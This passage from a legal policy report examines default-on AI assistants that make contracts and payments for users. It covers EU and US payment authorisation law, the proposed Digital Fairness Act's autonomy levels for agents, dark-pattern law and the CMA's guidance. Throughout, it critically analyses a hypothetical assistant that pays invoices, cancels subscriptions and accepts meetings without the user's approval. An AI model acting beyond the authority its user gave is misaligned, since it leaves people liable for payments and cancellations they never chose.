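- Extras: a trader needs express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader inferred consent from a default option that the customer had to reject, such as a ticked box for travel insurance, the customer can reclaim the money (Article 22).
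- The order button: a customer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay. A button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, or the order doesn't bind the customer (Article 8).
- Unsolicited goods and services: a consumer owes nothing for something a trader supplied without an order, and silence doesn't count as consent (Article 27).

The rule on extras would apply most directly to a maker that switched on an assistant and charged extra for it in a contract the customer was just entering.

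The order button was meant for human readers. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a hotel booking, that only the words on the button matter in deciding whether the customer was warned clearly enough. When an assistant presses the button, no human reads those words. If the customer chose to use the assistant, the shop could argue that they accepted its clicks as their own. If the maker switched it on, the customer made no such choice and has a better argument that they never acknowledged anything. But the shop may have followed every rule and may be unable to tell software from a person.

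Article 27 has a similar limit. If the printer's maker sells the ink and its own software placed the order, the maker has supplied goods that nobody requested, and the customer can keep them without paying. If the ink comes from an independent shop, that shop did receive an order and will argue that the goods were solicited.

Consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so. An unwanted cartridge order is therefore fairly easy to undo. But the right doesn't cover a hotel room for a fixed date or goods made to order, and it is of little use to someone who discovers the purchase a month later.

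Britain kept versions of these rules after leaving the EU. The DRCF's joint statement *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026) sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents.

### How European banks check payments

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, either individually or as part of a series. If the payer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the payer of fraud. The bank's record that someone used the card or login does not necessarily prove that the payer consented.

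Banks must also apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments that the payer starts. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (a phone), and something they are (a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval must be tied to a particular amount and recipient. If the assistant tried to transfer €400 to a plumber, the bank would ask the user to approve €400 for that plumber.

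The example assistant shows no confirmation prompts, but in Europe the bank would add one to many of the assistant's payments. The bank may skip this check for online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many the customer makes in a row or how much they add up to. It may also skip it for recipients on the customer's trusted list, repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and some payments it rates as low risk. The customer must go through strong authentication to create the trusted list or start the repeated series, so these two exceptions rest on an earlier express act. The small-payment exception requires no such act, so a default-on assistant could use it to pay for small things the user never approved.

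When a bank chooses not to require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This gives the bank a financial reason to require strong authentication. A company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts needs a licence and may act only at the customer's request, so the assistant's maker could not gain the ability to start such payments simply by releasing an update.

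Card payments that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly subscription, usually need strong authentication only when the customer sets up the agreement. If a user had saved a card with the maker for another purpose, the dispute would be about what that first approval covered.

### Unauthorised transfers in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of strong customer authentication, so users depend more on getting their money back afterwards. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, and Regulation E, which puts it into effect, protect consumers whose money leaves a bank account electronically. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer usually loses at most $50. A transfer is unauthorised if it meets all of these conditions:

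1. Someone other than the consumer started it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

Each condition is a problem when the example assistant pays a bill. If the assistant is the user's tool, the user arguably started the transfer, so the first condition is not met. If it is the maker's tool, the maker started the transfer, and the user can argue that a default setting gives no actual authority. The third condition is not met whenever the bill was genuine, because the payment cleared a debt the user owed. A passive user therefore has a realistic claim mainly over false or mistaken invoices.

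Regulation E also has an exception that could defeat even that claim. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device" (a card, code or other way of reaching the account), unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. The official commentary applies the exception to people who go beyond their instructions, so a customer who lends a relative a bank card to buy groceries is fully liable if the relative also buys a television.

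A user who once typed card or bank details into an email program to pay for extra storage might be in the same position. The bank could argue that by giving the maker an access device, the user authorised every payment the assistant later made with it. The user could answer that the details were for a different purpose and that the assistant didn't exist at the time. The commentary's treatment of the relative suggests that exceeding the purpose isn't enough to make a payment unauthorised, although the relative at least received some authority to make payments. The commentary also protects consumers whose details someone obtained by fraud, but a maker that discloses its new feature in an update notice has probably not committed fraud. The bank, rather than the user, bears the burden of proof on whether a transfer was authorised.

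Someone who deliberately connects an agent to a bank account has a much weaker claim, because they gave it access so that it could make payments. If a criminal then tricks the agent with a false invoice, the user may have to bear the loss.

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A shop's reasonable belief that the buyer had authority can therefore matter more for a credit card than for a debit card, where the test refers only to actual authority. American regulators have also acted against companies that charged parents for their children's in-app purchases without the parents' consent.

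### Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Fairness Act

Most of these rules govern the shop or the bank, and none requires the maker of an assistant to ask users how far the assistant may go in making contracts for them. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would impose that duty. It would turn the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new duties for digital markets, including a ban on manipulative interfaces.

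The need for such a rule had been in dispute for at least a year. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, argued that a new act would duplicate existing law, which already guaranteed transparency and human oversight where companies automate. The Portuguese consumer group DECO disagreed in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025), arguing that people are often unaware that they have made a contract with a chatbot or virtual assistant, and that default settings may have misled them. The industry's argument is fairly strong for bank payments, where approval is already the norm, but weaker for contracts, because the order button protects people only if they see it.

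Article 3 of the proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including making contracts, without needing a human to intervene. An AI system still meets the definition if a human oversees it. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, cites Bristows's point that the definition isn't tied to the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The Commission had already looked at such tools in its earlier review of consumer law, where, according to the law firm Freshfields, the examples of automated contracting included printers that reorder ink and virtual assistants that buy according to preset settings.

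Article 26 applies to any trader that offers consumers an automated system, whether a shop with its own assistant or an independent company whose agent buys from many shops. At first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy:

- Confirm everything: the system asks before it makes any contract.
- Confirm some contracts: the consumer sets the criteria, such as a maximum price or a period for which the choice is valid.
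- Confirm nothing: the system makes contracts on its own.

Consumers could change their choice at any time, and the trader would have to provide settings that are easy to find and understand. According to Dolejš, the trader would also have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. That record could later help show what authority the consumer gave and when.

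Before asking for confirmation, the system must present the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. A consumer who chooses full autonomy would not receive this information beforehand, but would keep the same consumer rights as any other buyer. Legal 500 notes that the proposal's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that using an agent doesn't waive those rights.

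Under Article 26, a maker could still install an agentic feature by default and let it look for offers, but the consumer would have to choose its level of autonomy, including whether it has standing authority to make contracts. A preselected "confirm nothing" setting would not count as the consumer's express choice. The proposal ties this choice to the consumer's "first use", which suits an agent that someone opens deliberately better than one that starts by itself. For the latter, the phrase makes sense only if the consumer is asked before the agent makes its first contract.

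#### Payments from sellers

If an agent's maker receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. The recitals mention sponsored suggestions and a seller's preference for particular products.

Suppose one AI travel agent charges users €10 a month and another takes a commission from hotels. A user could let the first book any room under €150 without asking, but the second would have to stop whenever a commission was at stake. Legal 500 compares the rule to an agent's duty of loyalty and expects it to allow autonomy only for agents without conflicts of interest. Dolejš says the aim is to keep AI agents from becoming "double agents". Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, considers the rules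 on agents the most innovative part of the proposal.

A shop's own assistant might never qualify for full autonomy, because the shop earns money from every sale. That would be sensible for a printer that orders its maker's ink at the maker's price. But it would also affect services that customers like because they need no attention, such as regular cat food deliveries that the software schedules.

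#### Software on both sides

Article 27 relaxes some information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated, since a shopping agent doesn't need the seller to display information in large print. This saves sellers effort but makes the buyer's agent more important. If the consumer has chosen not to confirm anything, the contract may be formed before either side has shown a human the terms.

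#### Actions outside the rules

Article 26 is about contracts, and the three levels of autonomy do not cover an agent that deletes files, answers a friend, accepts a meeting or discloses a document without making a contract. Some of these actions will have legal effects and bring the software within the definition of an automated system, but the definition alone doesn't require a confirmation prompt. Financial services also fall outside Article 26, so an agent that takes out a loan or buys insurance would come under the EU's financial laws instead.

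Earlier proposals were wider than the Commission's three-way choice, which refers only to contracts that the agent proposes. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarises a paper in which Busch called for standard interfaces, with built-in confirmation, through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw. Busch nevertheless welcomed the Commission's proposal in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, for closing a gap left by the EU's laws on AI and online platforms, and said the new rules for agents should keep consumers in control of automated purchases.

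The act would protect only consumers. An assistant on an employee's account may accept a supplier's quote before the employer knows about it. If the company has put that employee in charge of buying, the supplier can reasonably rely on the message, and the company may have to honour the quote. Regulation E and the Consumer Rights Directive don't cover ordinary business purchases either, so a business has more reason than a consumer to check what an update allows before employees receive it.

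#### Enforcement and timing

A breach of Article 26 would count as an unfair commercial practice in itself, so an authority would not have to prove that the practice misled anyone. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could investigate certain infringements across several countries and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Companies outside the EU would have to comply when they target EU consumers.

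The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and either could change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. According to the blog, that is short for a law that requires companies to redesign so many interfaces. Busch and colleagues refer to a timetable under which the act would apply in full by 2030.

### Invoices and subscriptions

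The example assistant ships with standing authority from its maker to pay every invoice it finds, but under the rules above, a passive user has usually given it no authority. The outcome then depends on the invoice.

If the user owed the money, the supplier can normally keep the payment because it settled a real debt. The user may still lose, for example, the chance to dispute faulty work before paying or to wait until payday. Courts are unlikely to treat one such payment as approval of all future ones, but a user who sees several and doesn't object strengthens the maker's case.

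If the invoice is false, there is no debt and no contract. In Europe, the bank would probably have asked the user to approve the payment, and a user who approved it will struggle to call it unauthorised. If the bank skipped the check, a passive user has a good claim to a refund. In the United States, the outcome may depend on whether the user ever gave the maker card or bank details. That is a poor way to decide who bears the loss, because someone who saved a card years earlier made no decision about an assistant.

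Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act might not cover either kind of invoice. The three levels of autonomy govern the making of new contracts, but paying a genuine bill carries out an existing one, and a fraudulent bill has no contract behind it. The act could therefore require the assistant to ask before it orders a €5 notebook but not before it pays a €5,000 invoice. In Europe, payment law mostly fills that gap.

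Cancelling a subscription ends a contract, so the three-way choice probably doesn't cover that either, though agency law does. A company that receives a cancellation from a customer's account will usually act on it, and the customer may notice only when the service stops. A passive user could argue that the cancellation had no effect because nobody authorised it. Under German law, a notice that ends a contract is generally invalid if the person who gave it for someone else had no authority, unless the recipient accepted the lack of authority or did not object to it. But it isn't clear that a court would apply a rule about human representatives to software, and winning would not recover photographs that the service had deleted in the meantime.

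A mistaken cancellation can also cost more than a mistaken purchase. A consumer can return most goods within 14 days but has no general right to undo a cancellation and get the old price back. The company might reinstate the contract out of goodwill.

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription* that Article 20 of the proposed act would require businesses to remind consumers before a free trial ends and get their active acceptance before charging them. Busch and colleagues note a gap for trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro. The rule would leave the assistant with fewer forgotten subscriptions to cancel. If the assistant could also answer the reminder, it could turn a trial into a paid contract. The consumer's choice under Article 26 should then determine whether the assistant must ask first.

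A maker that wants its assistant to have reliable authority can ask the user for it. The maker could let the user approve payments to named suppliers up to a monthly limit, keep a record of that choice, and ask for approval before each cancellation. These approvals would support actual authority by telling the assistant what the user wants. In a dispute with a bank or supplier, both the maker and the user could show what the assistant was allowed to do.

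## When a default-on setting counts as a dark pattern

A software maker can design a permission prompt so that "yes" is much easier to press than "no", or turn a feature on without asking and make the off switch hard to find. The designer Harry Brignull named such designs "dark patterns" in 2010. Several legal systems now restrict them, often without using the term. For the example assistant, the main dispute is whether turning a feature on by default is itself a dark pattern, or becomes one only when the maker adds something such as a hard-to-find off switch.

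### Bare defaults and what makers add to them

*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), by Colin Gray and colleagues, uses examples collected by designers to define five groups of dark patterns: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. It puts preselection under interface interference and describes it as a default choice that the company wants but that is often against the user's interests. A 2022 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) similarly describes a default that is good for the company but not for the user. By these definitions, a pre-ticked box for travel insurance is usually a dark pattern, but a spam filter that is on by default is not. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* is stricter and lists pre-ticked boxes and confusing toggles as deceptive design regardless of whom they benefit.

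A test based on users' interests is hard to apply when the maker doesn't know what passive users want. But a default that the maker announces clearly and that people can reverse in one step doesn't deceive or obstruct anyone, so it isn't a dark pattern, though it may be unwise or break other rules. An unannounced default is harder to defend, because part of its effect depends on people not knowing about it.

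Many disputes are about what the maker adds to the default. Four additions are common, and the European Data Protection Board has its own names for some of them:

| What the maker adds | Usual category | The Board's term |
|---|---|---|
| The off switch is several menus deep or has a misleading label | Obstruction | "Privacy maze" or "longer than necessary" |
| The program keeps asking people who refused to change their minds | Nagging | "Continuous prompting" |
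| An update turns the feature back on | Sneaking | No exact term |
| Refusing also disables functions that don't need the feature | Forced action | No exact term, but consent may not be free |

A weekly message that reads "Are you sure you don't want the assistant?" is nagging, because the user has already made that decision. Confirmation prompts are different, even if the user sees several a day, because each one concerns a new action.

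Updates sometimes turn a setting back on by accident. A maker may rename a feature or split one setting into three and fail to carry over the user's earlier refusal. The user loses the same protection whether or not the maker intended it. Makers can avoid this, as Firefox does with AI controls that persist through updates.

Whether a lost function is "unrelated" depends on how the software works. If a user stops the assistant from reading mail, it can't draft replies, so losing that function isn't a penalty for refusing. But if mail search also stops, even though it worked before the assistant existed, the maker is penalising the user for refusing.

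### Experiments on acceptance rates

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), measured how much these designs change what people agree to. They recruited a sample that resembled the American adult population, asked about attitudes to privacy, and then offered each person a data protection plan that was free at first and carried a monthly fee later. The plan didn't exist, but participants learned that only afterwards. Chance decided which version of the offer they saw:

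- Plain: two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".
- Mild: the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, or "Other options". People who chose the second had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason.
- Aggressive: people who kept refusing also had to sit through screens about identity theft, each with a countdown, and answer a confusingly worded final question.

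| Version | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

The last figure leaves out people who abandoned the survey. Counting them as refusals lowers it to about 37%, still more than three times the rate for the plain version.

The aggressive version made people angry but the mild version did not, so a company that wanted sign-ups without complaints would choose the mild one. Less educated participants were more likely to give in to the mild design. Raising the monthly fee from about $9 to about $39 did not clearly change acceptance, which is hard to explain if people were weighing the offer.

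The mild version in the first experiment combined preselection with obstruction and loaded wording, so the results don't isolate the effect of preselection. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately in a second, larger experiment. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction increased acceptance most. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act immediately had no effect. The most effective tactics all go beyond setting a default, which supports judging an update screen mainly by what it hides and how hard it makes refusal.

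These participants also had to answer the offer before continuing. Users of the example assistant don't have to answer anything, so inattention adds to any effect of the screen's design.

Later work supports the main result but not every detail. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Amit Zac and colleagues, 2025) again found that dark patterns were effective, but found little evidence that income, education or age predicts who is susceptible. If that is right, a maker can't protect people by exempting a "vulnerable" group from a bad design. A 2022 study for the European Commission found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps it examined, and preselection was among the most common.

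### The EU's unfair practices directive

The EU still judges consumer software mainly under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists the parts that already apply to dark patterns: the articles on misleading and aggressive practices, and a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. A general clause prohibits any other practice that falls short of professional diligence (the care a trader should take towards consumers) and is likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. None of these rules requires proof that the trader intended to manipulate anyone.

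Under the directive, a practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A large default effect, such as the assistant's invented 75 points, is good evidence of the second condition. But the effect would be the same if most people had read a clear notice and chosen to ignore it, so it doesn't prove that anything impaired their ability to decide.

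In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice considered a related practice, an Italian bank's presentation of loans and insurance together. The Court accepted that biases can affect even an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. But it declined to treat this framing as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority has to show that the particular practice was likely to distort consumers' behaviour. A default also frames a choice, so the ruling suggests that a default isn't automatically unfair, and that a software maker can't defend one by assuming a perfectly attentive user.

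The four additions are easier to bring within the directive:

- A hidden switch can be a misleading omission if people don't receive information they need in time to act on it. It can also contribute to an aggressive practice, since the directive treats disproportionate barriers to exercising contractual rights as a sign of one.
- Repeated prompts are relevant because persistence is another sign of aggression. The blacklist also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by email or other remote media. In 2021, the Court applied this to advertisements that appear among a user's emails, if they appear often enough. A prompt inside the program to buy a paid assistant would be a natural extension, but a prompt to use a free one is less clearly a solicitation.
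- A setting that comes back on makes the maker's earlier statement that the feature was "off" misleading.
- Taking away search to punish a refusal could be undue influence, which means using a position of power to apply pressure.

Two newer entries on the blacklist cover software updates. Since 27 September 2026, traders may not present an update as necessary when it only improves features, or withhold the fact that an update will make a digital service work worse. A maker that installs the example assistant under the heading "Required security update" would break the first rule if the update contained no security fix.

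It is unclear whether leaving a free feature on counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision the directive protects. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission says that continuing to use a service counts. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed act would write this reading into law.

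### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines: making one option more prominent, repeatedly prompting users for a choice they have already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

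The article would not help users of the example assistant. An online platform stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. According to the act's preamble, email and private messaging fall outside that definition. Browsers and office programs on a person's own computer don't normally fit it either.

Article 25 also excludes practices that the unfair practices directive or the GDPR covers, so it applies to few disputes over defaults. A European dispute like the one over Meta's Muse Image would involve a platform but mostly concern personal data, so the GDPR would govern it.

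Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in a policy brief for the DSA Observatory, see a deeper problem in the directive and Article 25, which both test whether a design impaired a particular decision, while companies can wear people down through many small influences. An agentic feature that asks for slightly more authority each month would be an example, because each request might look harmless by itself. Albert, Sax and Helberger note that the Digital Services Act gives consumers no concrete rights against a platform over dark patterns. They also conclude that the largest platforms, which must assess the risks of their own designs, have largely avoided examining their interfaces in three rounds of assessments.

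### Data protection guidance on deceptive design

European data protection regulators are the strictest about settings that are simply on by default. The European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on deceptive design include "deceptive snugness", in which a service enables its most data-invasive options by default, even if the maker hides nothing and doesn't prompt users repeatedly. The Board relies on evidence that people tend to keep default settings.

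The guidelines address social media, but they interpret the GDPR's general duties of fairness, transparency and data protection by default, which also apply to an email program. The example assistant fits the description well because it can read the whole mailbox from the start.

Data protection law covers only the use of personal data, not whether the assistant may make payments. In workplaces, though, it may be the only one of these European rules that applies, because the consumer laws protect people only when they act outside their trade or profession.

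### Britain and the CMA's papers on AI agents

Britain's rules on unfair practices have been in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 since April 2025. Like the EU directive, the Act has tests for misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence, and a list of banned practices. For anything not on the list, an authority generally has to show that the practice would probably change the average consumer's transactional decision. An update notice that describes a feature as "help with your email" but doesn't mention payments would plausibly be a misleading omission.

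Enforcement has changed more than the tests have. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) previously had to go to court, but it can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The CMA has long treated defaults as a possible source of harm. *Harmful design in digital markets* (2023), which it published with the Information Commissioner's Office, lists default settings, bundled consent and wording that shames people for refusing among five practices that can lead people to make poor choices about their data. The regulators wanted companies to consider whether a default served users and to let people change it easily, but they didn't oppose all defaults.

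On 9 March 2026, the CMA published a research report on agentic AI and consumers, along with guidance for businesses. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the report says agents could save people time, but warns that personalised help may turn into manipulation, lock-in and loss of agency. Lock-in matters for defaults because an assistant becomes harder to give up each month as it learns a user's suppliers and habits.

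Under the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The business must train the agent to obtain any consent that consumer law requires, check the agent's work regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. Most of the examples involve agents that deal with a company's own customers, such as by handling refunds. One involves an agent that provides a service by finding the cheapest deals for people who have described what they want.

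The guidance doesn't discuss whether an agent may be on by default, but its principle still applies to the example assistant. If the assistant tells a user that turning it off is risky, the statement counts as the maker's, as it would if a salesperson had made it. If the assistant makes it hard to cancel its own paid version or get a refund, the maker can't blame the model. The CMA also uses AI agents to look for infringements, according to HSF Kramer, so it may notice a bad screen even if few users complain.

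### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and doesn't mention dark patterns. The FTC applies two separate tests.

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. It looks at the overall impression, so an accurate sentence at the bottom of a long notice doesn't correct a misleading headline. If the update screen promises "smarter replies" and the assistant also pays bills, leaving out the bill payments is material to almost anyone. A setting that turns itself back on after the user has turned it off can also be deceptive, because "off" implies that it will stay off.

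A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Small losses can add up to a substantial injury when many people suffer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the assistant makes a mistaken $40 payment for one in 500 of its 7.5 million passive users. Those 15,000 people would lose $600,000 in total. They could reasonably have avoided the loss if they saw a clear message with an off button, but not if they never learned of the feature.

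The maker would then point to the time the assistant saves everyone else. The FTC could answer that it is challenging the practice of switching payments on without asking, and that users who want them could get nearly all the same benefit by opting in. On that comparison, the maker has to justify only what the default adds to an opt-in setting, which is convenience for passive users who would have liked the function but never got round to choosing it, and unwanted payments for the others.

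A default that only rearranges a menu or suggests text will rarely meet the injury test. American law is therefore more permissive than European data protection guidance about features that read data but take no action. However, FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms so it can use people's data for AI.

### Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act

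The Commission's proposal of November 2026 would give the EU a general ban on manipulative interfaces. Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. The rule would therefore cover an email program, and it would close the gap left by the Digital Services Act's exclusion for practices covered by older laws.

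The proposal also carries over the directive's rules, including the general clause. A breach of Article 10 or Article 26 would be unfair in itself.

#### The ten blacklisted designs

Article 10(2) refers to a list of deceptive designs in a new Part III of Annex I, which would be unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš counts 62 banned practices in the annex, of which ten are dark patterns. Three of them are:

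- creating an impression that a product is scarce;
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice;
- making it seem that the consumer has no option except the highlighted one.

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the Commission's example of a dark pattern is a false claim that a product has almost sold out. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), published two days before the proposal, also mentions fake notifications.

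These reports list only some of the ten designs, and preselection is not among those listed. A maker should check Part III of the annex before relying on a pre-ticked box, and again during the negotiations.

The ban on making one option look like the only one could cover many update screens, even if the list of banned practices doesn't include preselection. A large "Continue" button with a pale link beneath it may make people think they have to accept the assistant. "Keep on" and "Turn off" buttons of the same size would not give that impression, even though the assistant is already running.

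If the list doesn't include preselection, a default could still breach the general ban in Article 10(1), but the authority would have to show that the design was likely to deceive, manipulate or distort. The Commission could later settle the matter under Article 10(3), which would let it add to or change the listed designs through delegated acts, without a full new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over this power because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

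Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the act's chapter on digital fairness, which includes Article 26 on agents' autonomy. A maker that let people choose "confirm everything" and then asked them every day to switch to "confirm nothing" could therefore break Article 29, whether or not nagging is on the blacklist.

#### Criticisms of its scope

The critics disagree about whether the proposal covers too little or puts the duty on the wrong people. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the blacklist but object that it extends only to digital practices. They would let the Commission update the whole list, so that the law doesn't depend on the technology a trader uses. This change would make little difference for a switch on a screen but would matter more for an assistant that persuades people by telephone.

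In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, credits the Commission with years of serious work but argues that users would still bear too much responsibility for dealing with manipulation. EDRi had asked for more in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which proposed that features that encourage people to spend time or money stay off until the user explicitly chooses them, with a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again. Under that rule, nobody would have to prove that a default-on shopping agent was manipulative.

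Other proposals would shift the burden of proof to companies. Albert, Sax and Helberger wanted traders to demonstrate that their designs don't exploit consumers, because companies hold the evidence. This would be practical for defaults, since the maker can measure the default effect by experiment, while an outside authority usually sees only one version. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, asked the EU in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to make fairness by design and by default part of professional diligence. A maker would then have to justify its default settings before release.

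Industry's objection to new duties has some merit here, because a ban on "manipulation" gives a maker less guidance than a list of banned practices, and a cautious company might respond by asking about every harmless feature. But existing laws leave gaps for this kind of software. For example, the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the AI Act imposes few obligations on chatbots and customer service assistants unless they use explicitly manipulative practices. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That total covers the whole package and doesn't show how much harm default settings cause.

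### Changes to a product already bought

Even an honest update screen may announce something the customer never agreed to buy. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 regulates changes to digital services that a trader supplies over a period, including many that people "pay" for with personal data. Under Article 19, the trader may go beyond the changes needed to keep the service working as promised only if:

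- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the trader tells the consumer about it clearly.

A stricter rule applies when a change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way. The trader must explain the change reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

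The maker would say that an assistant adds to the email program and harms nothing. This argument is convincing if the assistant runs only when the customer selects it from a menu. It is much less convincing if the assistant answers invitations and cancels subscriptions, because the customer can no longer use the mailbox without checking what the software has done. The directive requires an objective assessment, so one person's dislike of AI isn't enough.

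Consumers lose the right to leave if the trader lets them keep the service without the change, at no extra cost and in working order. An effective off switch can therefore protect the maker as well as the user. A switch that people can't find, that the next update reverses, or that also disables search hardly lets them keep the old service.

Article 19 has two large gaps. It applies only to contracts made since 1 January 2022, so a person who opened a mailbox in 2015 may not be able to rely on it. It also doesn't cover software that is part of a physical product and covered by the sales contract, such as the software in a printer. The EU's separate directive on the sale of goods has no equivalent rule on modifications.

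British law gives less protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader whose contract allows changes to digital content may add new features, as long as the content still matches its description and meets the usual quality standards. American consumers depend mainly on the contract and the FTC Act.

### Two update screens for the example assistant

A maker or a regulator can apply these tests by asking the following questions in order. A "no" to any of the first four points to a dark pattern. The last two can rule out a default even if it is not a dark pattern.

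1. Does the screen say what the feature will do, including its most serious action?
2. Can people refuse as easily as they can accept?
3. Does a refusal last, without repeated prompts or a reset in the next update?
4. Do people who refuse keep everything that doesn't need the feature?
5. Does the feature wait for the user before it uses data or takes actions that need permission?
6. If the product is already in use, does the contract allow the change, and can the customer keep the old version or leave?

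The two screens below are invented, and the assistant is on by default in both. Screen A has the heading "Required update", the slogan "an inbox that works harder for you", a large "Continue" button, and a grey "Preferences" link that leads to a switch three menus away. Turning the assistant off also disables mail search, the program prompts the user again every week, and each monthly update turns the assistant back on.

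Screen B displays a notice that the assistant reads the whole mailbox, drafts replies, accepts meetings, cancels subscriptions and pays invoices. It has two buttons of the same size, "Keep on" and "Turn off". Turning the assistant off is permanent and affects nothing else, but the assistant starts work without waiting for an answer.

| Question | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Says what it does | No. It omits payments, and "required" is false unless the update is necessary | Yes |
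| 2. Equal effort to refuse | No. This is obstruction, and the screen may suggest that there is only one option | Yes, for people who see the screen |
| 3. Refusal lasts | No. This is nagging, and the reset makes "off" misleading | Yes |
| 4. Nothing else lost | No. This is forced action | Yes |
| 5. Waits for the user | No | No |
| 6. Change allowed | Doubtful, since the customer can't really keep the old service | Probably, if the contract gives a valid reason |

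Screen A would be hard to defend under any of the consumer laws above, and its false heading would fall under the EU's blacklist. Screen B would probably pass most of the tests for manipulation. A European data protection regulator could still object that its most invasive options are on by default, and the FTC could ask whether people who never opened the message had any real chance to avoid a wrong payment.

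The maker could fix Screen B by changing "Keep on" to "Turn on" and leaving the assistant off until someone presses it. The same change would not fix Screen A, because people would still be agreeing to payments that the screen doesn't mention.

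## What enforcement has achieved

No authority has yet penalised a company because software it had switched on by default acted on its own. The closest cases concern payments that account holders never approved, settings that collected data without consent, and a chatbot that Meta built into WhatsApp. Consumer law can get people refunds, data protection law can stop a particular use of data, and competition law mainly protects rival companies.

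### In-app purchases at Apple, Google and Amazon

Around 2011, many free-to-download games began selling virtual goods to the children who played them, and app stores charged the parents' accounts. In 2014, the FTC brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon, arguing that it was unfair to charge people without their express, informed consent.

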